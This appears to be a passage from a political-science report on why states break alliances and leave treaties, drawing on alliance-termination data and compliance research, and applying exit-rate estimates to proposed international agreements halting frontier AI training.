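Most of this research uses the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which Leeds, Ritter and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944*. Version 5.1 covers alliances signed between 1815 and 2018, according to the QoG Institute. An alliance here means a written agreement between independent states to cooperate in a military crisis. Members may promise to defend each other, join in an attack, stay neutral or only consult.

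The political scientists Leeds and Savun used these data to study why alliances end. They published the results in 2007 as *Terminating Alliances*, but the figures below come from their fuller 2006 manuscript, *Premature Alliance Termination*. Their sample has 304 bilateral alliances formed from 1816 to 1989 and followed to the end of 2001.

| How the alliance ended | What counts | Number | Average length |
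|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | A member broke a major promise or abandoned the alliance before its scheduled end | 105 | 8.8 years |
| Renegotiation | The members changed their main military promises | 75 | 14.3 years |
| Fulfillment | The alliance reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| Loss of independence | A member could no longer run its own foreign policy, for reasons unrelated to its ally | 33 | 11.2 years |
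| None of these | The alliance was still in force, or a new one with the same promises had replaced it | 44 | |

Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938 illustrates the categories. It ended Germany's alliance with Austria by violation and Austria's alliance with Hungary and Italy by loss of independence.

The coders relied first on what governments said. If both allies still recognized an alliance, the coders treated it as continuing, even when one ally had apparently broken it. By that rule, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk would not have ended the ABM Treaty, because the United States stayed in. Where the coders found no such statements, they treated an alliance as over if its fixed term ran out, a member clearly violated a major provision, the members broke off diplomatic relations, or they signed a new agreement that absorbed or contradicted the old one. Otherwise they assumed that it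 continued. They may therefore have counted some alliances that both governments had forgotten as still in force, which would make the exit rate look lower than it was.

The dataset counts an alliance as ended by a change of government only if the new government said so. The Soviet government renounced Russia's alliances in 1917, but Russia's government in 1991 promised to keep the Soviet Union's agreements. If every revolution were coded as ending a country's alliances, revolutions would appear to end alliances even when the new government kept them.

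Violation is broader than withdrawal because it includes breach as well as early exit. Leeds and Savun did not try to identify which ally was responsible for a violation, since each has a reason to blame the other.

### How often allies leave

About a third of the alliances in the sample (105 of 304) ended in violation. The statistical model covers 289 of them, for a total of 3,878 alliance-years. Dividing the 105 violations by those years gives a rate of 2.7 percent a year, or slightly less if some of the violations were in the 15 alliances that the model omits. Renegotiation adds another 1.9 percent a year.

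The violation rate is about fifty times the rate at which states unilaterally ended bilateral investment treaties before 2010 (0.05 percent per treaty-year). It is much closer to the rate at which the United States withdrew from its arms treaties with Russia (2.0 percent per treaty-year). If one ally is responsible for each violation, the rate per party-year is about 1.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for the arms treaties. The rates for these two kinds of bilateral security agreement are therefore of the same order of magnitude, although the arms-treaty rate is based on only two exits and excludes breaches.

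The sample excludes alliances with three or more members, such as NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Many of its alliances also date from before the Second World War, when no state had nuclear weapons. The 2.7 percent figure is an average over almost two centuries, so it may be a poor guide to any one decade.

Renegotiation produced a weaker agreement in 39 of the 75 cases, but not in the other 36. Alliances that lasted to their scheduled end were on average shorter than those that a member violated, so a short duration does not by itself show that an alliance was unreliable.

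### What changes before an alliance ends

Leeds and Savun reason that a government would not have taken on the burden of forming an alliance unless it was worth having at the time, so something must have changed if the government later wants to leave. They compared each year's conditions with those in the year the alliance began, whereas earlier studies by Morrow and Bennett looked at changes within five-year periods.

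They measured four changes, and a change in either ally was enough:

- **Power.** A state's share of the world's military and economic capabilities moved by more than 10 percent. A state that began with 5 percent of the total would qualify once its share fell below 4.5 percent or rose above 5.5 percent. This can happen without any effort on its part, because other states grow or shrink.
- **Political institutions.** A state moved at least two points on an 11-point scale of democracy or of autocracy.
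- **External threat.** The combined capabilities of unfriendly neighbors and major powers fell by more than 30 percent. A country counted as unfriendly if it had no alliance with the state and its foreign policy differed markedly from the state's.
- **Outside alliances.** A state formed a new alliance with a third country that year.

Leeds and Savun used a Cox model, the kind of survival model that Haftel and Thompson used for investment treaties. Because an alliance can end in several ways, they estimated one model for violation and another for renegotiation. Each model counts only one kind of ending, and an alliance that ends in another way drops out of the analysis at that point. This assumes that the risks of the different endings are independent once the model accounts for the measured circumstances. The assumption is doubtful, since an ally that gets better terms has less reason to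 leave.

The table converts the coefficients for violation into multipliers of the yearly risk, with 95 percent intervals. The last column applies each multiplier to an alliance that would otherwise have a 2 percent yearly chance of violation. The 2 percent figure is illustrative and was set slightly below the average because the average includes many alliances whose circumstances had already changed.

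| Circumstance | Risk of violation multiplied by | 95% interval | Yearly chance, from a base of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power changed | 2.5 | 1.4–4.6 | 5.0% |
| New outside alliance | 2.2 | 1.5–3.3 | 4.3% |
| Political institutions changed | 1.8 | 1.04–3.0 | 3.5% |
| External threat fell | 1.4 | 0.8–2.2 | 2.7% |
| One ally a democracy, instead of neither | 0.46 | 0.27–0.77 | 0.9% |
| One major and one minor power | 0.41 | 0.25–0.67 | 0.8% |
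| Agreement also covers non-military cooperation | 0.38 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.8% |
| One step up a three-level scale of peacetime military coordination | 2.0 | 1.5–2.7 | 4.0% |

A change in power raises the yearly risk of an alliance being violated from 2 to 5 percent. Over ten years, the chance of a violation would rise from 18 to 40 percent, provided that the alliance did not end for another reason first. This is a large effect, but the alliance would still be more likely than not to last the decade without a violation.

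The finding on power is the best supported of the four. It held when Leeds and Savun moved the threshold from 10 percent to anything between 5 and 30 percent, and Morrow had found something similar in 1991. Leeds and Savun expected both gains and losses of power to lead to broken alliances, because a stronger state needs its ally less and a weaker one has less to offer. Their measure treats gains and losses as the same thing, so it can't show which of them matters. It therefore doesn't test the claim that declining states are the ones that leave international organizations.

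Changes in political institutions probably matter too, though the interval only just excludes no effect. Bennett's earlier study found no significant relationship, but it grouped all kinds of alliance endings together, which could have hidden an effect on violation alone.

The evidence on falling threat is weak. Leeds and Savun report that a fall in threat raises the combined risk of violation and renegotiation by 62 percent, but the result is statistically significant only when they set the threshold for a fall at 30 percent. Other thresholds from 10 to 50 percent gave effects in the same direction, but none was significant. They attribute this to a noisy measure, which is plausible, but a result that depends on one threshold out of several deserves little weight.

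New outside alliances have the largest effect on renegotiation, where they multiply the yearly risk by six. Some of that increase reflects reverse causation, because a government that has already decided to drop an ally will look for a new one first. Leeds and Savun say their estimate for the combined risk is probably misleading for this reason.

### Promises that last longer

Leeds and Savun found that some alliances were less prone to violation even when circumstances changed. They describe violation as 55 percent less likely when the allies are democracies, but their coefficient implies a 55 percent reduction for each democratic ally, or about 79 percent when both are democracies. Only about 21 alliances, 7 percent of the sample, were between two democracies, so the larger figure depends heavily on the model's assumption that the second democracy lowers the risk by the same proportion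 as the first.

Part of this reliability may come from democracies making promises that are easier to keep. Alliances among democracies more often require members only to consult, and their defense pacts more often limit the situations in which a member must fight. The model cannot remove this selection effect because it has no variable for how much the allies promised.

The same problem affects the finding that alliances that also covered non-military cooperation, such as trade or borders, were 62 percent less likely to end in violation. A government that breaks such an agreement loses more, but governments that sign broad agreements may also have been friendlier to begin with.

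Formal ratification had no detectable effect on violation, with an interval from a 57 percent reduction to an increase of nearly 50 percent. Agreements with a set duration or terms for ending them were no less likely to be violated, but they were 2.7 times as likely to end in renegotiation. Leeds and Savun were surprised by the result on military coordination because they had expected joint commands and bases to hold allies together. They suggest that some ambitious plans collapse before anyone carries them out, as a 1980 agreement to merge the Syrian and Libyan armed forces did.

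### New leaders and their supporters

A country can change its policies without changing its institutions, for instance when a party backed by labor unions replaces one backed by business. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) collected data on when new leaders came to power with support from different social groups than their predecessors, and tested whether these changes led states to abandon bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001.

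Non-democracies abandoned alliances before their scheduled end more often when the groups supporting their leader changed, but such changes had no effect in democracies. Leeds and colleagues conclude that democratic institutions limit the influence of new interests. Democratic leaders usually need broad support and must work through legislatures and courts, so a new leader has less reason and less freedom to abandon an alliance.

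Changes in a leader's supporters may also be a better measure than changes in institutions. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, which studies how hostile relationships between states end, objects that researchers often use regime transitions to stand in for a change in the ruling group, though one frequently happens without the other. A dictator can lose power to a rival faction that keeps the dictatorship, and a measure of institutions would record no change. If that objection is right, the multiplier of 1.8 for institutional change probably understates the effect of a change of rulers in an autocracy.

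Mattes and Leeds later extended the argument in a book. In the interview *Book Talk*, Mattes (2023) presents the book's claim that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people generally assume, despite presidents as different as Obama, Trump and Biden. The pattern also appears in United Nations votes and economic sanctions. Trade is an exception, because new leaders with different supporters change trade policy in democracies too. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds said that Brexit and some of Trump's changes may be exceptions, but that political polarization and democratic backsliding could affect the pattern in countries like the United States.

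That caveat matters for arms limits. Both American withdrawals from treaties with Russia followed a change of president, even though the United States is a democracy. They could be chance exceptions to a pattern that holds only on average. It seems at least as likely that an agreement with a rival has less domestic support than an alliance does, so a candidate can campaign against it with little political risk.

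### Promising help and promising restraint

Leeds and Savun excluded agreements that contain only a promise not to attack. They argued that such pacts require no active coordination and probably last or fail for the same reasons that peace does. These are the agreements in the dataset most like an arms limit, whose parties also promise restraint rather than help, so the estimates omit the closest comparison. The sample does include promises of neutrality, which are also promises of restraint, but doesn't separate them from other alliance commitments.

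A shift in power can have a different effect on a treaty between rivals. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and each gets a share in proportion to its military strength. A treaty sets equal limits on their weapons, so each gets 50. Without the treaty, each would spend 10 units on an arms race.

| Shares of strength in a race | Each state's result in a race | Who gains by leaving the treaty |
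|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 | Neither |
| 70 and 30 | 60 and 20 | The stronger state |

When two rivals under an arms treaty are equally strong, both prefer to keep it. If one grows until it would end an arms race with 70 percent of their combined strength, it gains 10 units by leaving, while the declining state would lose 30. But the same shift between allies gives both a reason to reconsider the alliance, since the stronger one needs less help and gets less in return. An arms limit is therefore most at risk from the party that expects to win a race, and the alliance data provide no evidence about that party in particular.

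Such a treaty need not fail. In the example, any new limits that gave the rising state between 60 and 80 units would leave both states better off than a race would. But the declining state would have to accept lasting inferiority in writing, and both would have to believe that the balance would not soon shift again.

Falling threat gives allies less reason to stay together, if it has any effect at all. But states are more likely to leave arms limits when threat rises, as some did with the Mine Ban Convention. A multiplier for threat estimated in one setting therefore cannot be applied to the other, because even its sign would be wrong.

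The effect of domestic change on exit is harder to predict, because a new ruling group may end its predecessor's rivalries as well as its alliances. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* argues that shifts in the groups that support a leader are a fundamental cause of the end of rivalries. A new government could thus abandon an arms limit because it dislikes the deal, or find the deal easy to keep because it no longer fears the other side.

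Violations are also easier to observe in alliances than in arms agreements between rivals. An ally that fails to fight does so publicly, so historians can record most serious violations. A rival that builds forbidden weapons tries to hide them, as the Soviet Union did. Even if allies and rivals broke their promises equally often, historians would therefore record fewer violations by rivals.

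## What predicts exit across the treaty types

The table compares five predictors of exit across six families of treaties. "Supported" means exit is more likely where the predictor is present or, for treaty design, that some feature of the text affects how likely exit is. "Mixed" means the evidence points both ways or is too imprecise to tell. "Untested" means none of the studies and cases described so far is relevant, though others may be.

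| Predictor | International organizations | Human rights and courts | Trade and investment | Environmental | Arms control | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of government or regime | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Supported |
| Rising compliance cost | Untested | Mixed | Supported | Mixed | Supported | Untested |
| Shift in relative power | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Supported |
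| Divergence from other members | Supported | Supported | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
| Treaty design | Mixed | Supported | Untested | Untested | Mixed | Supported |

No cell is marked "contradicted", because studies that find no clear effect usually cover too few exits to rule out an effect. The quality of the evidence also varies by column. Most of the evidence on organizations and alliances comes from regressions, while the environmental and arms control columns are based on a handful of cases. The investment evidence is mostly about renegotiation, and the alliance evidence counts breaches as well as exits.

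There is some evidence in every treaty family that a change of government predicts exit, but it is mixed in five of the six, partly because new leaders change policy in both directions. Military rulers in the Sahel moved to leave the International Criminal Court, while new governments in Hungary and The Gambia canceled their predecessors' exits. A regression that treats every change of government alike averages such cases together and may find no effect. Similarly, Warren reports that shifts in the governing party, whether to the left or the right, affect compliance with a commitment to the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

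A growing burden predicts exit best when a state can't escape it without leaving the treaty. Investor claims are such a burden, but a government that dislikes its trade or climate commitments can raise tariffs or weaken its pledge and remain a member. Researchers can count investor claims, but for most other treaties nobody measures the burden independently of the decision to leave, so it is easy to conclude that the burden must have been heavy because the state left.

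Costs may matter less if a domestic group wants to keep the treaty. Nzelibe (2018) argues in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* that treaties are most vulnerable to withdrawal when governments negotiated them without conflict among domestic groups. A treaty that passed without a struggle may have no organized supporters when a later government attacks it. The UN climate convention, which the US Senate approved unanimously and the United States is now leaving, fits this argument. But legislatures have also approved many other treaties without a fight, and no state has ever tried to leave them.

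### Decline or rise in power

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether states leave when they are losing power or gaining it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that declining states are more likely to leave international organizations, while rising states wait. Leeds and Savun found that a change in either ally's power makes the violation of an alliance more likely, but their measure does not distinguish gains from losses. In the example of two rivals under an arms treaty, the state that expected to win a race had the most to gain by leaving.

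These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a state's present strength affects whether it would gain from leaving at all, while the trend in its strength affects whether it leaves now or waits. The next table extends the arms treaty example, in which each state gets 50 units while the treaty lasts and loses 10 in an arms race. It assumes that the balance of strength at the moment of exit permanently determines the outcome.

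| State | Share of strength now | Share in ten years | Result if it leaves now | Result if it leaves in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but declining | 70 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal but rising | 50 | 70 | 40 | 60 |

The declining state does best by leaving now, while it can still win. The rising state does better to stay for now, but it has a reason to leave later. A five-year study of the two would find that decline predicts exit, and a twenty-year study might find that both decline and rise do. If the balance kept shifting after the exit, the declining state would gain less from leaving, because its rival would eventually catch up anyway.

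Exit also depends on the kind of agreement. A state that leaves an organization often wants better terms and may return once it gets them, so it has reason to leave when its bargaining power is greatest. By contrast, a state that leaves an arms limit accepts an arms race it can't easily stop.

The existing tests measured changes in power over different periods, so they can't separate these possibilities. A better test would record each party's relative power and whether it was rising or falling. The American exits from arms treaties don't settle the question either. The United States was far stronger than Russia when it left the ABM Treaty, but when it left the INF Treaty its power was declining relative to China, which was not a party.

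### Treaty texts and political trust

Bang-Jensen found that precision and delegation make exit more likely, while a procedure for resolving disputes may make it less likely. She based this finding on texts that she labeled with supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled and then labels the remaining texts.

Precision and delegation may matter because exact rules leave a government less room to claim that it is complying, and an outside body can rule against it. A dispute procedure also gives a government a way to pursue a complaint without leaving the treaty. South Africa planned to pursue its complaint this way after it decided to stay in the International Criminal Court.

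However, a court that resolves disputes is also a body to which states have delegated authority, so it could count toward both a feature that raises the risk of exit and one that lowers it, depending on how the labels separate the two. The software also makes some labeling mistakes, which probably make the real effects look smaller if they are random.

The finding on delegation doesn't settle the dispute over whether states leave organizations with more authority, because most treaties have no organization attached.

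Drafters choose a treaty's design to suit the problem they face, so any effect of the design on exit is hard to isolate. Koremenos found that treaties have longer notice periods where states are tempted to cheat. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) argues that exit clauses in bilateral investment treaties depend on uncertainty in domestic politics and on the difficulty of making credible commitments abroad. Suppose a long notice period halves the exit rate, but drafters use it only where members would otherwise leave twice as often. Treaties with long and short notice periods would then lose members at the same rate, and the longer period would seem to have no effect.

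Bang-Jensen theorizes that political trust, meaning people's general confidence in their political system, shapes leaders' beliefs about what makes international law legitimate. That would explain why high trust goes with more principled exits and fewer pragmatic ones in her European data.

A count that combines both kinds of exit could hide this effect. For example, high trust might raise principled exits from 2 to 4 in 10,000 party-years and lower pragmatic ones from 4 to 2, leaving the total at 6. Trust is therefore more useful for predicting why a state would leave than whether it will. Countries with high trust also tend to be richer and better governed, so trust itself may not cause the difference.

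### Do treaties hold states, or do states pick easy treaties?

A low exit rate can mean that a treaty keeps states from leaving or that they never had much reason to leave. Research on compliance faced the same problem. By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that this evidence suffered from a selection effect.

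States avoid agreements that they expect to break, so a good record of compliance may only show that they promised little. "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" illustrates this with school orchestras. If a district cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent and they still make no more mistakes than those in a neighboring district, the rehearsals were not necessarily a waste of money, because the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

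Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. To show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, they model two states that each start with a 100 percent tariff. As the promised cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

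Their examples include several arms treaties. The first agreement limiting US and Soviet long-range missiles froze land-based launchers at their existing number, and the second would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. They also argue that most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

They considered the INF Treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the START agreements deeper, but weren't sure how much deeper, because the Soviet Union's collapse had changed what Moscow would have done without them. The treaties' later history fits their argument, since the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia left the conventional forces treaty, and START I expired. Three treaties are too few to prove that depth causes exit, particularly because all three involved the same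 two rivals.

The argument applies to exit as well as compliance, so a low exit rate among shallow treaties is weak evidence about a demanding one.

A treaty's members may also differ from other states in ways unrelated to its terms. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this possibility using Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and other everyday transactions. Beth Simmons had earlier found that acceptance made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

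The raw difference is even larger. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, and the others did so in 76 percent. But von Stein found that much of the change came before countries signed. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent. The IMF usually urged countries to accept the article only after they had reduced or lifted their restrictions.

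Some relevant differences between countries, such as a government's commitment to open markets, cannot be observed directly. Von Stein therefore modeled together which countries sign and which restrict payments, allowing for unmeasured traits that affect both. This reduced the estimated effect of signing to about 13 percentage points, and she concluded that the commitment did little to constrain states beyond the conditions that led them to sign.

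Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and constrain the ones that join. A government usually signs because it intends to comply, but it may later face pressures it didn't foresee, and the risk to its reputation then gives it a reason to keep complying. Governments may also lift restrictions early because they are about to sign, in which case the early change is partly an effect of the treaty.

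They also objected to the statistics. When they kept the rest of von Stein's model the same and removed only the correction for selection, the estimates changed little:

| Time since the country's last restriction | Effect without the correction | Effect with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 13.7 points | 9.8 points |
| Second year | 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

Most of the gap between 27 and 13 points therefore came from other choices, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. Simmons and Hopkins then compared countries that signed with similar countries that did not, a method called matching, and found effects close to the original ones.

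Their reply shows that selection explains less of the gap than von Stein claimed, but it doesn't eliminate her concern, because matching can only make countries similar on characteristics that researchers have measured. Neither study has data on exit, since a country can't formally withdraw its acceptance of Article VIII.

The critique by Downs and colleagues is a reason not to apply a low exit rate from undemanding treaties to a demanding one. Von Stein's results also caution against applying a rate from states that joined willingly to states that others had to press into joining. But if Simmons and Hopkins are right that membership itself makes states more reluctant to go back on a commitment, selection is unlikely to fully explain a low rate.

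### Causes and associations

Most findings about why states leave treaties are associations. The studies most likely to have identified causes are about compliance or what happens after an exit.

| Finding | Method | Cause or association? |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reduces later cooperation with the state that left (Schmidt) | Comparison of changes among members and outsiders | Cause, if both groups would otherwise have changed alike |
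| Accepting Article VIII reduces payment restrictions (Simmons and Hopkins) | Matching | Cause, if no important unmeasured difference remains |
| Partisan shifts alter compliance with Article VIII (Warren) | Matching | Cause, on the same condition |
| Divergence from other members predicts exit from organizations | Regression | Association |
| Investor claims predict the renegotiation of investment treaties | Regression | Association |
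| Changes in power predict the violation of alliances | Regression | Association |
| Precision, delegation and political trust predict exit (Bang-Jensen) | Statistical models using labeled texts and surveys | Association |

An association can be enough to forecast exit if the conditions behind it persist, but it is a poor basis for drafting a treaty. If delegation is associated with exit only because states delegate authority in treaties that are already demanding, removing the inspectors would not prevent withdrawals.

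### Forecasting a rare event

Even a predictor with a large effect gives mostly false alarms when exit is rare. Suppose there are 20 exits in 10,000 party-years, and a warning sign present in 1,000 of those party-years triples the chance of exit. The exit rate is then about 0.17 percent without the sign and 0.5 percent with it, so about 995 of the 1,000 warnings would be false alarms.

| | Party-years | Exits | Party-years without an exit |
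|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 1,000 | 5 | 995 |
| Sign absent | 9,000 | 15 | 8,985 |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 |

A forecaster who predicts an exit whenever the sign appears will catch 5 exits, miss 15 and raise 995 false alarms. Always predicting that states will stay produces only 20 mistakes, but is useless to anyone who needs a warning.

Even a stronger sign would raise many false alarms. If it multiplied the chance of exit by 21, the estimated effect of the largest economy leaving an organization, it would catch 14 of the 20 exits but raise 986 false alarms. A sign that preceded every exit would still raise 980, because it appears in 1,000 party-years and there are only 20 exits. Weyrauch calls such false alarms in the data on organizations "excess zeros".

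Threats to leave are a better warning. If states carry out about 10 percent of them, there are nine false alarms for every exit, compared with 199 for the sign that triples the exit rate. Schmidt notes that unilateral exits rarely come as a surprise, because threats and negotiations often precede them. Formal notices are more reliable still. Two of the five notices to leave the International Criminal Court with known outcomes ended in exit. But these warnings come late, and a notice may leave the other parties only a few months to respond.

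Weaker signs are more useful for judging a whole treaty than a single party. Suppose a treaty has 20 parties that decide independently over ten years. If none of them ever shows the sign that triples the exit rate, the chance that at least one leaves is about 28 percent. If all of them show it throughout, the chance is about 63 percent, although each party still has a 99.5 percent chance of staying in any given year.

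## What the record implies for a halt to frontier AI training

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement halts frontier AI training, so there are no withdrawals to count. Governments have only held talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks includes that promise, and Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

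The United Nations has made no more progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries agreed on November 21 to spend two more years discussing a possible accord, which would cover weapons rather than training. Two days later, the UN Secretary-General asked states to set up a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

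American law does not require a halt either. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law on November 30 that would slow development. The law might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

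### Exit terms in the proposals

Researchers have drafted several agreements to limit AI training. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.

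The most detailed exit terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be catastrophic. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much computing, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

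The agreement has no end date. Its withdrawal article repeats the supreme-interests clause from arms control treaties and requires 12 months' notice. During the notice period, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, under inspection. Afterward, the remaining parties may still act against it if credible evidence shows it is working toward superintelligence. They can start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A state could therefore leave the agreement without escaping the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duties during the notice period go beyond the precedents they readily found.

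*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the If Anyone Builds It website, was published with a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its withdrawal article is nearly identical.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) instead recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed.

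Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Government AI safety institutes would test models trained above a computing threshold, and states would have to pause development of any model the institutes found to pose an unacceptable risk.

| Proposal | Duration | Notice | Duties of the departing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
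| If Anyone Builds It | Unlimited | 12 months | The same |
| Finke | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | 4 months | None specified |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | None specified |

If states adopted the conditional treaty without exit terms, the Vienna Convention's default rules on withdrawal would apply. A party could also invoke the convention's Article 62, which allows exit after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that a likely example would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A legal dispute over whether this justified exit could last longer than the parties would be willing to wait.

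### Which past treaties resemble a halt?

There is a good case that a halt would last. States leave multilateral treaties at a rate of roughly 0.03 to 0.14 percent per party-year. They carry out about a tenth of their threats to leave international organizations, and about half of the states that leave later return. New governments in Hungary and The Gambia canceled their predecessors' withdrawals from the International Criminal Court during the one-year notice period. Rivals can also keep agreements for a long time. The two treaties of unlimited duration between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, each lasted about 30 years.

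A halt might be even more durable than those treaties because an AI race could end in a catastrophe that harms the winner too. In the earlier example of an arms limit, each state gets 50 units while the treaty lasts, and a state that expects to win a race gets 60 by leaving. Suppose the race has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that leaves the state with nothing. Leaving is then worth 60 × (1 − p), which exceeds 50 only if p is below about 17 percent. If the catastrophe would also destroy 500 units of other things the state values, leaving is better only if p is below about 1.8 percent.

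Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. A government that accepted that figure would leave in the first version of the example and stay in the second. Its decision would depend on how likely it thought the catastrophe was and how much it expected to lose.

A treaty can't stop those beliefs from changing, however. The government that signs a halt will probably take the danger seriously, but its successor may not. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". Any ten-year period includes at least two American presidential elections, and both US withdrawals from arms treaties with Russia followed a change of president. China doesn't hold such elections, but non-democracies are more likely to abandon alliances when a new leader relies on different supporters. Fear of catastrophe is also a weaker reason to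 stay if a state thinks its rival is racing anyway, because its own restraint would no longer prevent the danger.

One reason to expect exit from a halt is that its main parties, the United States and China, are rivals. In arms control, the rivals were the United States and Russia, which left treaties at a rate of roughly 1 percent per party-year, compared with 0.02 percent for other states. The United States and China would also give up a lot by complying if, as Finke assumes, unrestricted AI would substantially raise economic growth. Each would be a pivotal party as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

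Arms control between rivals is the better reference class for estimating how often states would withdraw from a halt. The first reading relies mainly on states that gave up little by joining, and on organizations that can wait years for a member to return. It also shows that a notice of withdrawal doesn't always lead to an exit, and a halt might benefit from that too. But the arms control record is small and may not apply to China. It contains two exits from two-party treaties, both by the United States, and China has never had a comparable nuclear limit with the United States.

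### The chance of an exit within ten years

Two pivotal parties over ten years give 20 party-years in which an exit could end the halt. The table shows the calculated probability of at least one exit at several yearly exit rates.

| Yearly exit rate per party | Chance that at least one leaves in ten years | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.6% | Unilateral exits from multilateral treaties |
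| 0.15% | 3% | Close to Helfer's rate for all withdrawals (0.14%) |
| 1% | 18% | US and Russian exits from their two-party arms treaties |
| 3% | 46% | Near the top of the interval for those arms treaties |

The 18 percent row uses the arms control estimate, but the interval around that estimate runs from 0.12 to 3.7 percent a year. The data therefore cannot rule out annual rates of 0.15 or 3 percent, which give ten-year chances of 3 and 46 percent. Still, 18 percent is a more sensible starting point than 3 percent, because it is based on agreements in which rivals restrict themselves.

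The formula also assumes that the two parties decide independently. If the same events always led both to withdraw in the same year, a 1 percent rate would give a 10 percent chance instead of 18 percent.

The chance of losing a pivotal party also grows with the number of such parties. MIRI notes that Taiwan and the Netherlands control crucial links in the production of AI chips. If five parties were pivotal and each had a 1 percent yearly rate of withdrawal, the chance of losing at least one in ten years would be 39 percent. This estimate is probably too high, since a small chipmaking country would have less to gain from a race than a superpower would and would depend more on its allies.

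These figures cover only formal withdrawal. A party might instead break the halt in secret or let a fixed-term agreement expire, as the United States and Russia did with New START.

### What happens when a conditional halt takes effect

A constant yearly rate of withdrawal is a poor model for the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, because membership suddenly becomes more restrictive when the safety institutes find an unacceptable risk and trigger a pause. Until then, developers have to accept audits but can keep training larger models, so hardly any state has reason to leave.

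Suppose each of two parties has a yearly chance of leaving of 0.05 percent before the trigger and 3 percent after it. If the trigger never comes, the chance of losing at least one party in ten years is 1 percent. If it comes after five years, the chance is 27 percent, nearly all of it in the last five years. An analyst who projected the first five years forward would expect almost no exits.

Even without a trigger, five years with no withdrawal from a two-party treaty would be weak evidence that the exit rate is low, because they amount to only ten party-years. If each party had a 3 percent chance of leaving each year, there would still be a 74 percent chance of seeing no exit in that time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five years without an exit would rule out only rates above about 26 percent a year.

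Other treaties had few or no exits until circumstances changed. The Energy Charter Treaty's exit rate rose more than fiftyfold after 2021, and the Mine Ban Convention had about 3,900 party-years without an exit before five states left. A conditional halt would, by design, produce a similar jump in exits.

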